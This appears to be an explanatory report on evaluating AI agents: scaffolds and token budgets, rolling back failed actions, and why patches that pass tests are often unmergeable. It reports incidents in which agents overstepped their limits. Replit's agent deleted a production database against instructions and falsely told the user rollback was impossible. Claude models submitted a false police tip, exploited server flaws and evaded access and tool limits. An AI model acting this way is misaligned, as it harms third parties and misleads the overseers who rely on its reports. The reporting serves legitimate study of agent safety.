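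The table gives averages over the six models. The last two columns compare two ways of spending the same total number of tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget (points) | Solved in one long run | Solved in at least one of ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
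| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports a gain of about 25% on software engineering tasks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 tasks.

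The largest effects were in cybersecurity. AISI estimates an 80% time horizon for cyber tasks, which is the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time. For the strongest models, this rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget increased from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. One simulated attack on a company network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Earlier AISI work had found that success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled.

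A longer task needs more tokens for the same reason it needs more human hours. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from using more compute on a task of a given size. If the budget is too small for the task, a low score reflects the limit and is weak evidence of what the model can do. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human one minute and millions on a task that takes an hour, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

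### Several scores from the same runs

On Humanity's Last Exam, the first answer in a run was right about 24% of the time. When the models kept submitting answers without being told whether they were right, about 33% of runs contained at least one right answer. When they were told after each submission, about 50% of runs did. The models, questions and token limit were the same in all three cases.

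The 24% applies to a user who takes the model's first answer. To get the 33%, the user would need to recognise the right answer among several, which the benchmark's grader did for the researchers. The 50% also requires something to tell the model during the run that its earlier answers were wrong. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions beforehand, because a model that can keep submitting answers could guess until it chose the right option.

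Further submissions can also help without a grader. On SWE-Bench Pro, the scaffold gave no feedback and only asked the model to reconsider its approach and try again. The share of runs with a correct patch still rose from about 53% at the first submission to 66%. Models generally kept a correct patch once they reached it, so a developer who took the last patch would get the benefit. On HealthBench, however, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so a user who took the last answer would lose much of the gain.

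Grading errors can also inflate the gains from repeated attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared the AI judge for Humanity's Last Exam with two stronger models and found one false acceptance among 2,186 wrong answers. Over ten attempts, errors at that rate could add at most half a point, far less than the 19-point gain in the table. The judge's scores were much noisier on HealthBench, and the 28-point gain there is probably too large, though it is unclear by how much. The table's last column counts a question as solved if any of ten runs scores well enough, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel because they go in both directions about equally often, but this is true of an average, not of the best of ten runs. *The Capability Frontier*, a study of 21 models on 16 benchmarks, corrects for this upward bias.

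Readers often can't tell which kind of published score they are looking at. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed about 60 system cards, announcements, papers and leaderboards. Of these, 69% gave no token limit, 56% omitted the number of independent attempts per task and 46% omitted the number of submissions allowed. In its announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic documented a limit of a million tokens, one submission and five attempts per task for Terminal-Bench, but none of these for SWE-Bench Pro.

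### The ingredients of a scaffold

A higher score can come from more ability, from more attempts, or from information about the answer that leaks into the run.

| Ingredient | Would it exist in deployment? | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and context management | Yes, if the owner deploys the same software | Ability |
| More tokens | Yes, if the owner pays for them | Ability on long tasks, and room for more attempts within a run |
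| Parallel attempts with selection | The attempts, if failed ones do no harm; the selection, only if the owner has a check | Attempts |
| Sub-agents | Yes | Ability if they divide the work, attempts if they propose alternatives |
| Feedback from the grader | Only if the real task provides the same signal | Information about the answer |

Some designs combine these. Triframe's sub-agents make parallel attempts at each step, and Triframe uses the model's own ratings to choose among them before acting in the environment. This selection needs no hidden tests and leaves no failed attempts to undo, but the ratings can be wrong.

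Parallel attempts also seem to help less as models improve. On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting their budget among ten runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 solved more with one long run than with ten short ones.

McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback from a grader most realistic for tasks that already have an outside check, such as running code or checking a formal proof. It is also realistic for many cyberattacks, because an intruder trying to steal a file can see whether the theft worked. An evaluator who wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do should therefore allow a large budget, many attempts and this feedback. An employer deciding what to leave unreviewed needs the score of the system it will run. The 50% on Humanity's Last Exam could be a fair estimate for someone who can check each answer, but it could be far too high for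 someone who can't.

### Whether a better scaffold widens safe autonomy

Scaffolding can widen safe autonomy even though the underlying model stays the same, because people rely on the whole deployed system, which can include the scaffold.

Suppose an owner will stop reviewing a kind of task only if at most 5% of the delivered outputs are wrong, and the agent is right in 90% of single runs. Better tools and a larger budget raise that rate to 96%. If the deployed agent has the same tools and budget, 4% of its outputs are wrong, and the owner can stop reviewing them. A test can have a similar effect without improving the agent. If the test accepts every right output and rejects 60% of the wrong ones, about 4.3% of the accepted outputs are wrong when the agent is right 90% of the time. The owner can release the accepted outputs and send the rejected ones, 6% of the total, to a person.

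Now suppose an evaluator reaches 96% by running the original agent three times on each task and counting a success if any run passes hidden tests. An owner without those tests has no way to choose among the three outputs. Picking one at random gives a correct output 90% of the time, as before, but at three times the cost, so the higher score is no reason for this owner to review less.

An evaluation has to match the intended use in budget too. A company that limits its agents to 2.5 million tokens can't rely on a 14-hour horizon measured with 50 million, and even with the larger budget, one in five tasks of that length fails. Smaller differences can matter too. When METR moved its tasks to new evaluation software, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly lower. o3's estimated horizon on the original tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78, although the intervals around both figures are wide. An agent's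 owner should therefore measure again after changing the scaffold, as after changing the model.

Some work has no automatic tests. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that call for judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which suggests that a model would be a weak judge of several attempts at such work.

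Developers can try to build the missing check. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) describes work on a scaffold that builds complete applications without human intervention. Part of that work was to make the subjective quality of visual designs gradable. An owner who deploys such a grader with the agent can use it to choose among attempts. The owner can leave more work unreviewed if the grader rarely accepts designs that users would reject.

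## Undoing failed actions: a deleted database and a false police tip

Retrying is safe only if the failed attempt has no lasting effects. Changing a live database or submitting a form on someone else's website has lasting effects unless somebody can reverse them. Rollback means restoring a system to an earlier state after a failed action. Guo and colleagues list saving states and recovering from errors among the functions of a scaffold. Rollback can raise the agent's success rate and let an owner leave the agent unsupervised on work in which some mistakes are certain, but it helps only with mistakes the owner can reverse.

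### Checkpoint, act, check, restore

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a team of agents that repairs failures in cloud services without human help. One agent detects a failure and another diagnoses it. Neither may change anything. A third agent, the mitigation agent, carries out repairs, and a fourth reverses the ones that fail. Each repair goes through four steps:

1. The mitigation agent records the state of the system.
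2. It runs its repair plan, which may contain at most 20 commands.
3. It compares the severity of the failure before and after the plan.
4. If severity has not risen, it keeps the changes. If severity has risen or the system has crashed, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

Severity is a weighted sum of three counts:

severity = w₁ × active alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

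A complete outage has infinite severity. Suppose a service has a severity of 15, and the plan is to shut it down, install new software and start three copies. If the repair works, severity rises to 22 while the service is partly down, then falls to 11, so the agent keeps the changes. If the new software is faulty, severity rises to 24 and then 30. The undo agent brings it back to 15, and the mitigation agent can try a different plan from the same starting point.

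To make this possible, the software saves the previous state of each resource on a stack whenever the agent changes something. The undo agent reverses the changes one at a time, starting with the latest, by a fixed procedure that involves no judgment. The cloud platform keeps a description of what should be running and continually adjusts the system to match, so restoring the old description restores most of the system. STRATUS blocks commands that it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can. When the agent tries to delete a file, for example, the software moves the file to a backup volume instead.

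An earlier proposal, *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), applied the same idea to agents in general. It argued that people should be able to let an agent act and then validate the result, because they often find this easier than reading the agent's code beforehand. This is reasonable only if a bad result does limited harm, so *GoEX* combined an undo function with "damage confinement", which tightly limits what the agent can reach when no undo exists.

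### What the guarantee covers

Chen and colleagues prove a property they call transactional no-regression, which means that between repairs, severity never exceeds its level when the failure was first detected. The proof is by induction. The property holds at the start, and if it holds before an action, it also holds afterwards. Reading data doesn't change the system, a repair that the agent keeps leaves severity no higher than before, and a repair that it reverses returns the system to its state before the repair.

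The proof assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time and that undoing restores the earlier state exactly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that exact restoration is still difficult in practice, particularly for data inside applications and interactions with outside systems.

The guarantee also covers only what the severity score measures. If a repair silenced an alert by deleting customer records, and no alert tracked those records, severity would fall and the agent would keep the change. Separate rules should block destructive commands, but Chen and colleagues say the rules may miss some. The score also leaves out harm during a repair. In the example with faulty software, severity reached 30 before the undo. The other agents never see that state, but customers' requests would have failed in the meantime.

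A repair that achieves nothing can also pass, because severity only has to stay level. STRATUS's agents therefore use further checks, each of them weak, and stop only when all of them pass. The original alert must have cleared, user requests must succeed and the components must be running normally.

### Results with and without undo

Chen and colleagues tested the value of undoing on 13 repair problems from a benchmark named AIOpsLab, using GPT-4o.

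| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time per problem | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo, then retry (up to nine times) | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

Retrying without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt but cost nearly six times as much. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs make the system worse, which makes each new attempt harder. Retrying cost about $1.27 per solved problem with undo and about $4.03 without it. Thirteen problems are too few for precise estimates. A stronger model than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, would probably solve more problems at the first attempt and gain less from undoing.

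The scores on a second benchmark, ITBench, should be read more cautiously. STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems (50%), while the benchmark's own agent with the same model had solved 9.2%. Rollback had made it safe to try many repairs, and in eight ITBench problems STRATUS relied on restarting the failing components one by one. This worked because the software that injected the faults didn't recognise the restarted components. Chen and colleagues point out that restarting may not help in practice, especially if the cause is a wrong setting or broken hardware.

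Evidence from live systems is still scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, lists rollback of agent actions as a good practice. According to the review, the evidence for the practices it lists comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

### A task with 20 steps

If an agent gets each step of a 20-step task right 90% of the time and can't undo its mistakes, it will get the whole task right only 12% of the time (0.9^20).

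Now suppose a check notices 90% of wrong actions immediately. The software undoes each one, and the agent tries the step again. In any attempt at a step, there is a 90% chance of a right action, a 9% chance of a wrong one that the check notices, and a 1% chance of a wrong one that it misses. The step ends when the action is either right or wrong and unnoticed, so

chance that a step ends right = 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.01) = 98.9%

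chance that all 20 steps end right = 0.989^20, or about 80%

Every run now finishes, and four in five are correct. But the agent also takes about two wrong actions per run on average (20 × 0.09 / 0.91), which the software then has to undo. If 5% of those actions have irreversible effects, about one run in ten will leave one.

The owner could improve this system with a better check or a more accurate agent. In the table below, either change raises the share of correct runs to 98%, but their lasting effects differ greatly.

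| Steps right at first attempt | Wrong actions noticed | Runs that end right | Wrong actions undone per run | Runs with an effect that undoing can't remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 2.0 | 9% |
| 90% | 99% | 98% | 2.2 | 10% |
| 99% | 90% | 98% | 0.2 | 1% |

Better checks after an action can't reverse effects that are already permanent. Those effects can only be prevented if the agent makes fewer wrong attempts or if something stops the attempts before they take effect.

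Checking the final state doesn't detect these effects either. In the first row, between 7% and 8% of runs end in exactly the right state even though the agent did something irreversible along the way. τ-bench's database comparison would count these runs as successes.

The example favors rollback because it assumes that the check detects errors immediately. If the check detects an error five steps later, the software may have to undo five good steps as well, and each of those could have had permanent effects. The example also assumes that earlier failures don't affect the chance that a new attempt will succeed, but an agent that has misunderstood a step may repeat the same wrong action until it runs out of attempts.

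### Actions that succeed but look like failures

A check can also reject an action that worked. A coding agent in a retry loop then wastes an attempt, but an agent that makes payments may pay twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studies a common way for this to happen. An agent asks a payment service to charge a customer $1,200 for a subscription. The service makes the charge, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the agent receives only an error. If it repeats the request, the service charges the customer again, for a total of $2,400.

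The researchers ran each of 12 workflows in pairs, once normally and once with the confirmation removed. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, completed 83.5% of the normal runs. In pairs where the normal run succeeded, the run without the confirmation succeeded only 46.7% of the time. When the scaffold simply repeated failed calls, 53.3% of runs produced a duplicate effect. The commercial models tested also succeeded less often when the confirmation was removed.

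The outcome depended heavily on the service the agent called. Some services accept a unique key with each request and ignore a second request with the same key. Only three of the 12 workflows used such services. When the agent sent keys, all three recovered every time without duplicates, and successful recovery in the subscription workflow rose from 40% to 100%. A database migration was also safe from duplicates because the database blocked the same change from being applied twice. In five workflows with neither protection, repeating the call produced a duplicate in all 400 runs.

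Sah and colleagues also tested a scaffold that kept its own journal of changes. It recovered in 43.9% of cases, barely more than the 42.8% for plain repetition. The journal recorded that the agent had sent a request, but the scaffold couldn't query the service to find out whether the request had been carried out. The version they tested also had no instructions for reversing a change. A log on the agent's side is therefore not enough to undo a change on someone else's computer.

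### The database deleted at Replit

Replit's coding agent builds and runs applications on the company's platform. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with the agent and posting about the experience. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it then deleted the application's production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

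When Lemkin asked, the agent admitted deleting the data and breaking the instruction. It also told him that a rollback was impossible because Replit's rollback function didn't cover databases. Lemkin tried the function anyway, and it restored the data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He said the platform kept backups that could restore a whole project, and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. The company also planned a mode that would let users discuss plans with the agent without it changing the code.

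The data survived because the backup was outside the agent's control and Lemkin tested the agent's statement instead of relying on it. A user who believed the agent might have started rebuilding the database from other sources. That would have made a later restoration harder, because going back to the old copy would discard any new records. Owners need to know which data the platform can restore, and how, before an agent starts work, and they can find out by practising a restoration.

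Separating databases makes a wrong command less likely to reach important data, so it is closer to *GoEX*'s damage confinement than to undoing. It would also have protected Lemkin's data if the backup had failed.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Restoring Lemkin's database took one function on one company's platform. Anthropic had no such function for the cases it disclosed on October 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models on real systems:

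- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to evade limits in Claude's tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact". It also considered them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September, in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. The company didn't name the organisations and gave fewer details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Outsiders therefore have little basis for checking its assessment.

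The Philadelphia Police Department has confirmed one case. Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On the night of July 18, 2026, the model filled in the tip form on a page about an unsolved murder on the police department's website. It falsely wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", and made up a sighting of someone who matched the description near the street named on the page.

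ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions. They barred Claude from signing in or registering anywhere, buying anything, giving out personal details or making "destructive" submissions, but they did not forbid filling in and sending a form.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of the reported behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The police tip doesn't fit this description well. No restriction blocked the model from submitting the form, and it had to judge for itself whether a false statement to the police counted as "destructive". A rule against submitting any form would have left less to its judgment. In another case, a Claude model submitted forms on an undisclosed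 government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them.

Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on October 7. The police, who had been unaware of the tip, found it in the website's records, where it had gone to spam, and confirmed that it had never reached homicide investigators. They didn't explain why it had gone to spam.

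The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable" and said the company must strengthen its safeguards. It also noted that unsolved cases involve grieving families as well as investigators. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials later met with Anthropic's representatives.

The impact in Philadelphia was small, but not because Anthropic could reverse the action. If the tip had reached a detective, they might have spent hours looking for a person who didn't exist, and deleting the record in October would not have recovered that time. The model's action would have been the same either way. "Minimal impact" describes what happened after the action, so it is weak evidence of what similar actions would do on other websites.

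Anthropic notified the agencies involved, briefed the White House and said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outside websites from those evaluations much more reliably than trying to undo a submitted form. However, a test without the live web is less like the conditions in which customers use the model. The restriction also doesn't cover Anthropic's own everyday use of Claude, during which some of the reported cases happened.

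### Months before anyone noticed

Delays like the one in Philadelphia have happened elsewhere. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes in unusual detail how hard it can be to find a bad action in an agent's records. The company first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it thought Claude could have had internet access, and found the three incidents that it reported in July. In these incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to real systems.

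The search had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material to share with METR. They contained a fourth incident, an error from January that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as severe. Anthropic published this result on September 9 and found the police tip 19 days later. The tip doesn't contradict the result, because Anthropic considers it much less severe, but it shows that a search for the worst incidents can miss less severe harmful actions.

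People could not read millions of transcripts in time to reverse anything, so a company with this many agent runs has to rely on automatic checks. They are most useful for rollback if they run before or just after an action. If the company searches the transcripts only months later, backups may have expired and other people may have used the wrong information, but the company can still learn which rules to change and whom to notify.

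### Which actions can be undone

Rollback works only if someone notices the error, the owner has access to what the error changed, and nobody has acted on the result in the meantime. At Replit, Lemkin noticed the loss, the platform held a backup, and the rollback came before new work had replaced the old data. In Philadelphia, Anthropic noticed the false tip late and had no control over the police's records. Nobody had acted on the tip, but only because it had gone to spam.

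Sah and colleagues classify effects as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. A second action can make up for a compensatable effect, as a refund does for a wrong charge. The table applies these ideas to typical cases of common actions, though particular systems may differ.

| Action | How someone notices an error | Whether the owner can reach the effect | When others act on it | Usual result |
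|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a file in a private copy | Tests, or a comparison with the old version | Yes, through version control | When the owner merges or releases the file | Reversible |
| Writing to the owner's database | Built-in rules catch some errors; a plausible wrong value can stay for months | Yes, if a backup or log exists | When a person or program uses the record | Reversible at first, harder later |
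| Making a payment | Account statements or complaints | Partly, with help from the bank or recipient | When the recipient spends or relies on the money | Compensatable |
| Sending an email or submitting a form | A reply, or a review of the agent's records | Rarely, once it has left the owner's system | When the recipient reads it | Irreversible, though a correction may limit the harm |
| Disclosing private information | Often nobody notices | No, because others can copy it | Possibly at once | Irreversible |

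An owner can move an action from one row to another by rewording the request, for example by asking the agent to draft an email instead of sending it. A payment held in a queue for an hour can be reversed if a check runs within that hour. A file edit becomes much harder to reverse if the owner's software automatically releases every change to customers. Changing a leaked password limits the damage, but a leaked medical record has no equivalent remedy.

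Because of these differences, an owner can use rollback for most of a task and require human approval only for actions that rollback can't undo. In the 20-step example, suppose the permanent effects all come from one recognisable kind of action, such as sending messages, which makes up 5% of the agent's actions. A person who approves each message before it goes out would see about one per run. If that person stops nine in ten of the wrong ones, the share of runs that leave a permanent effect falls from about one in ten to about one in 100.

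## Code that passes the tests but would not be merged

Most coding benchmarks count a task as solved if the agent's patch passes a set of tests. In a real project, the maintainers, who decide which patches to merge into the version everyone uses, also read the code. In March 2026, METR published a study that compared test results with maintainers' judgments on the same patches.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

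METR took its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring. The agent gets a bug report or feature request and the code from before the human fix, but not the tests. Its patch has to pass every test. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved, and others check that existing features still work.

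The researchers recruited two maintainers from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each patch or requested changes.

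METR did not tell the maintainers who wrote each patch, though they could sometimes have guessed from its style. It told them that the patches had passed automated tests, because the maintainers could not run the project's usual checks on such old code. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review easier on the agents than a normal one.

For its main analysis, METR sent maintainers only the patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and assumed the maintainers would have rejected the rest. It checked this assumption on 31 failed patches covering 27 problems, and found one problem where a valid patch had failed the tests.

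### Allowing for disagreement about human code

Maintainers also disagree about code written by people. METR therefore mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had all merged years earlier. The reviewers accepted only 68% of them, and METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by this baseline.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 problems, 50 of its patches pass the tests, and maintainers accept 17. The raw acceptance rate is 17%, which is 33 points below the test score. Dividing it by 68%, the rate at which maintainers accepted the human patches, gives an adjusted rate of 25%, which is 25 points below the test score. After this adjustment, half of the patches that passed the tests would be good enough to merge.

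The real results were close to this example. Averaged over the five models, the acceptance rate was 34.9 points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

The baseline is imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. The usual formula for sampling error puts the true figure between about 55% and 80%. In the example, that would place the adjusted rate between 21% and 31%, at least 19 points below the test score, so the gap is too large to be explained by sampling error in the baseline. METR found a similar result with a more lenient standard, which counted a patch as successful if the maintainer considered it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the agents' scores were still only about half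 of their test scores.

METR also converted both verdicts into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. The exact figures are uncertain because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but METR considers the large difference between them robust.

### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not solve the problem or had bugs, some broke other code, and some were of poor quality, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

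The mix of failures varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that lacked the core functionality. The share of acceptable patches hardly rose with Claude Opus 4, but many more patches passed the tests and had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

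A patch rejected for quality may still fully fix the reported bug. Someone who needs to run the code only once can use it as it is, but maintainers who will look after it for ten years have good reason to refuse it. The figure of one half therefore combines code that doesn't work with working code that the maintainers would not want to keep. Only code that doesn't work is a false acceptance regardless of what the owner wanted.

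The gap may also be growing, but the evidence for this is weaker, and METR treats it as only suggestive. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5, which is significant only at the 10% level. Among models that were state of the art when released, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score.

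In METR's study, each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer usually revises a patch after the first review. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable patches, and it thinks better prompting and elicitation could fix many of the quality problems. This is an important limit on the study's evidence about capability, but it matters less for unattended work. An owner who merges whatever passes the tests gets the agent's first version, because nobody reviews it and asks for changes.

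### Merges in real projects

Projects accept agents' patches more often in ordinary use. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests (proposed code changes) from coding agents on GitHub and found that projects had merged 71% of them, including 84% of those for documentation. These figures can't be compared directly with METR's because programmers choose which jobs to give an agent and can ask for corrections before they merge.

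A patch can also stay unmerged for reasons that have little to do with the code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) studied 8,106 fixes by five agents. The unmerged ones often failed tests or were incomplete, but workflow and timing problems were also common.

A merge also doesn't confirm that a patch works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged patches that agents had written to fix performance problems. Only 18 delivered the improvement by the study's criterion, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. In 17 of 28 fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they could not show that the fix had any effect. It is hard to tell how fast a patch runs by reading it. The maintainers in METR's study also read code without running the project's checks, so they may have accepted some patches that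 were wrong.

### Newer models and stricter grading

The newest model in METR's study dates from September 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The best evidence on them comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark made by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each, and listed what they would require before merging a solution.

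Some requirements are "blockers", and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. A solution that meets them all gets a weighted score that also reflects lesser matters such as readability. The grading combines several kinds of check:

- hidden tests of the program's behaviour, which software can adapt to harmless differences such as a function's name;
- the project's own build and style checks;
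- limits on which files the agent may change and by how much;
- a run of the agent's own tests on the original faulty code, where they must fail;
- a review of code quality by an AI model.

The fourth check would have caught the useless tests in *Merged, Not Measured*. The task authors also checked their grading for both kinds of error by trying deliberately wrong or lazy solutions, which should fail, and valid solutions unlike their own, which should pass. Cognition measured a false-positive rate 81% lower for FrontierCode than for SWE-Bench Pro.

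One task shows how strict the grading is. The agent has to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is identical, so no test of the program's current behaviour could have caught the problem. But if someone later changes the function, for example to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainer had made correct use of the function a blocker, so the solution scored zero.

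In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on the 100 hardest tasks in version 1.1. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) then introduced larger tasks with 43% more blockers. Many of the new requirements concern thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the request doesn't mention. Opus 5.5 leads on version 2.0 with 45.5%.

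METR applied two standards to the same patches, whereas FrontierCode reports scores under one standard, on new and difficult tasks. A low FrontierCode score may reflect the difficulty of the tasks as much as the standard, so these scores are not direct evidence that the gap METR measured still exists. The table combines figures from FrontierCode 2.0 and Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) for three models. Unlike FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench usually gives the agent a detailed specification.

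| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% | 44.2% | 17.7% |

SWE-2 and Kimi K3 both score lower on Terminal-Bench 4 than on FrontierCode 1.1, so hard tasks can lower scores even without a review of code quality. FrontierCode still shows that the best current agents often fail to produce a mergeable patch on demanding tasks. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* lists a similar result for Senior SWE-bench, where the "tasteful solve rate" is 39.3% for Opus 5.5 and 36.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

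Cognition sells coding agents and has an interest in how they rank, although its own model, SWE-2, fell from third to sixth among the eight models it compared on both versions. When it launched the benchmark, Cognition said it had no plans to publish the tasks, since models might then learn the answers in training. Keeping them private protects the scores, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the blockers are reasonable.

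### Tests that reject good solutions

Outsiders can inspect SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI's audit of it found many tests with the opposite fault, which is that they reject correct code. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation. One problem, from the code checker pylint, is to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The hidden tests import a function named get_annotation, which the description does not mention, so a patch that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails.

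In another 26 problems, the tests covered features that the description left out. The original fix for one problem in sympy, a mathematics library, dealt with three bugs. The benchmark's description includes only one of them, but the tests check all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the bug they had been told about but failed on the other two.

The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible to pass from the description alone, an agent that did everything the descriptions asked would score 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

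OpenAI's finding can be compatible with METR's check, which found a wrongly rejected patch on only one problem in 27. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely, and counted tests that could reject a valid solution. METR counted valid patches that the tests had actually rejected, in a small, non-random sample. An unfair test can still reject mostly bad patches if most of the patches it receives are bad.

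Agents can also pass unfair tests if they have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new Django setting named edit_only, but the problem description doesn't specify that name. The model's written reasoning shows that it had learned of the setting from Django's release notes. Such a pass is weak evidence of how the agent would do on a company's private code, where it has no release notes to draw on. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

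OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. A review led by AI agents classed 200 tasks as broken, and human engineers classed 249. The faults included overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions, all of which can cause false rejections. But the engineers also found tasks whose tests covered too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. This was the fault they named most often for about 69 tasks (9.4%).

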